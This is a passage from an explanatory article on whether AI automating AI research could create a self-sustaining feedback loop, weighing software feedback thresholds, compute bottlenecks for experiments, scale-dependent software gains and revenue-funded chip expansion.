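At the highest rate, the observed 9% is already enough. But the 9% relies on the engineers' own judgement, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too generous. If Claude only doubles productivity, the gain is about 4% per point, which is too little in every row. Research effort may also have grown faster than threefold recently, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

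Even if the feedback passes the threshold, a shortage of computing power for experiments could weaken it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computation in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. A million artificial researchers would mostly wait for chips if every idea needed a large experiment, but they could make progress with the chips they have if they learned enough from small experiments or chose experiments much better than people do. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate how well research labour can replace computing power by comparing changes in their prices, but the results were inconclusive. The cap of about 30 times that Forethought examined depends on an assumption about the same quantity.

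Chips could also limit software progress if improvements depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that many past improvements helped large models much more than small ones, so those improvements might have helped little if computing power had stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training computation multiplied by either software efficiency or training computation, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of computation, raising efficiency from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing until the developer gets more chips. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a more optimistic explanation of why past improvements favored large models, which is that researchers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them, and might have found others if chips had been scarce.

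Progress could also come in spurts, because AI helps more with some parts of the work than with others. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the computation. If AI makes one a thousand times more efficient and leaves the other unchanged, the total falls by just under half. Early gains are likely in work that a computer can check, such as making code run faster, while better architectures take more effort to test.

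More capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for more chips and creates a separate feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues explain that growth can sustain itself if several loops pass the threshold together, even if none does alone. With software feedback at 0.56, the economic loops would have to contribute at least 0.44 to reach the threshold of 1, and they would probably work more slowly because data centres take time to build.

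Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. But total investment in AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of the world's economic output. If OpenAI and Anthropic together use 20% of the world's AI chips and expand a third faster than the industry, they will use about 80% within five years. After that, quadrupling their computing power each year would require the world's investment to more than double annually, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI greatly accelerates economic growth. If investment stayed flat and chips kept improving at the recent rate, each year's purchases would still provide about 49% more computing power than the previous year's.
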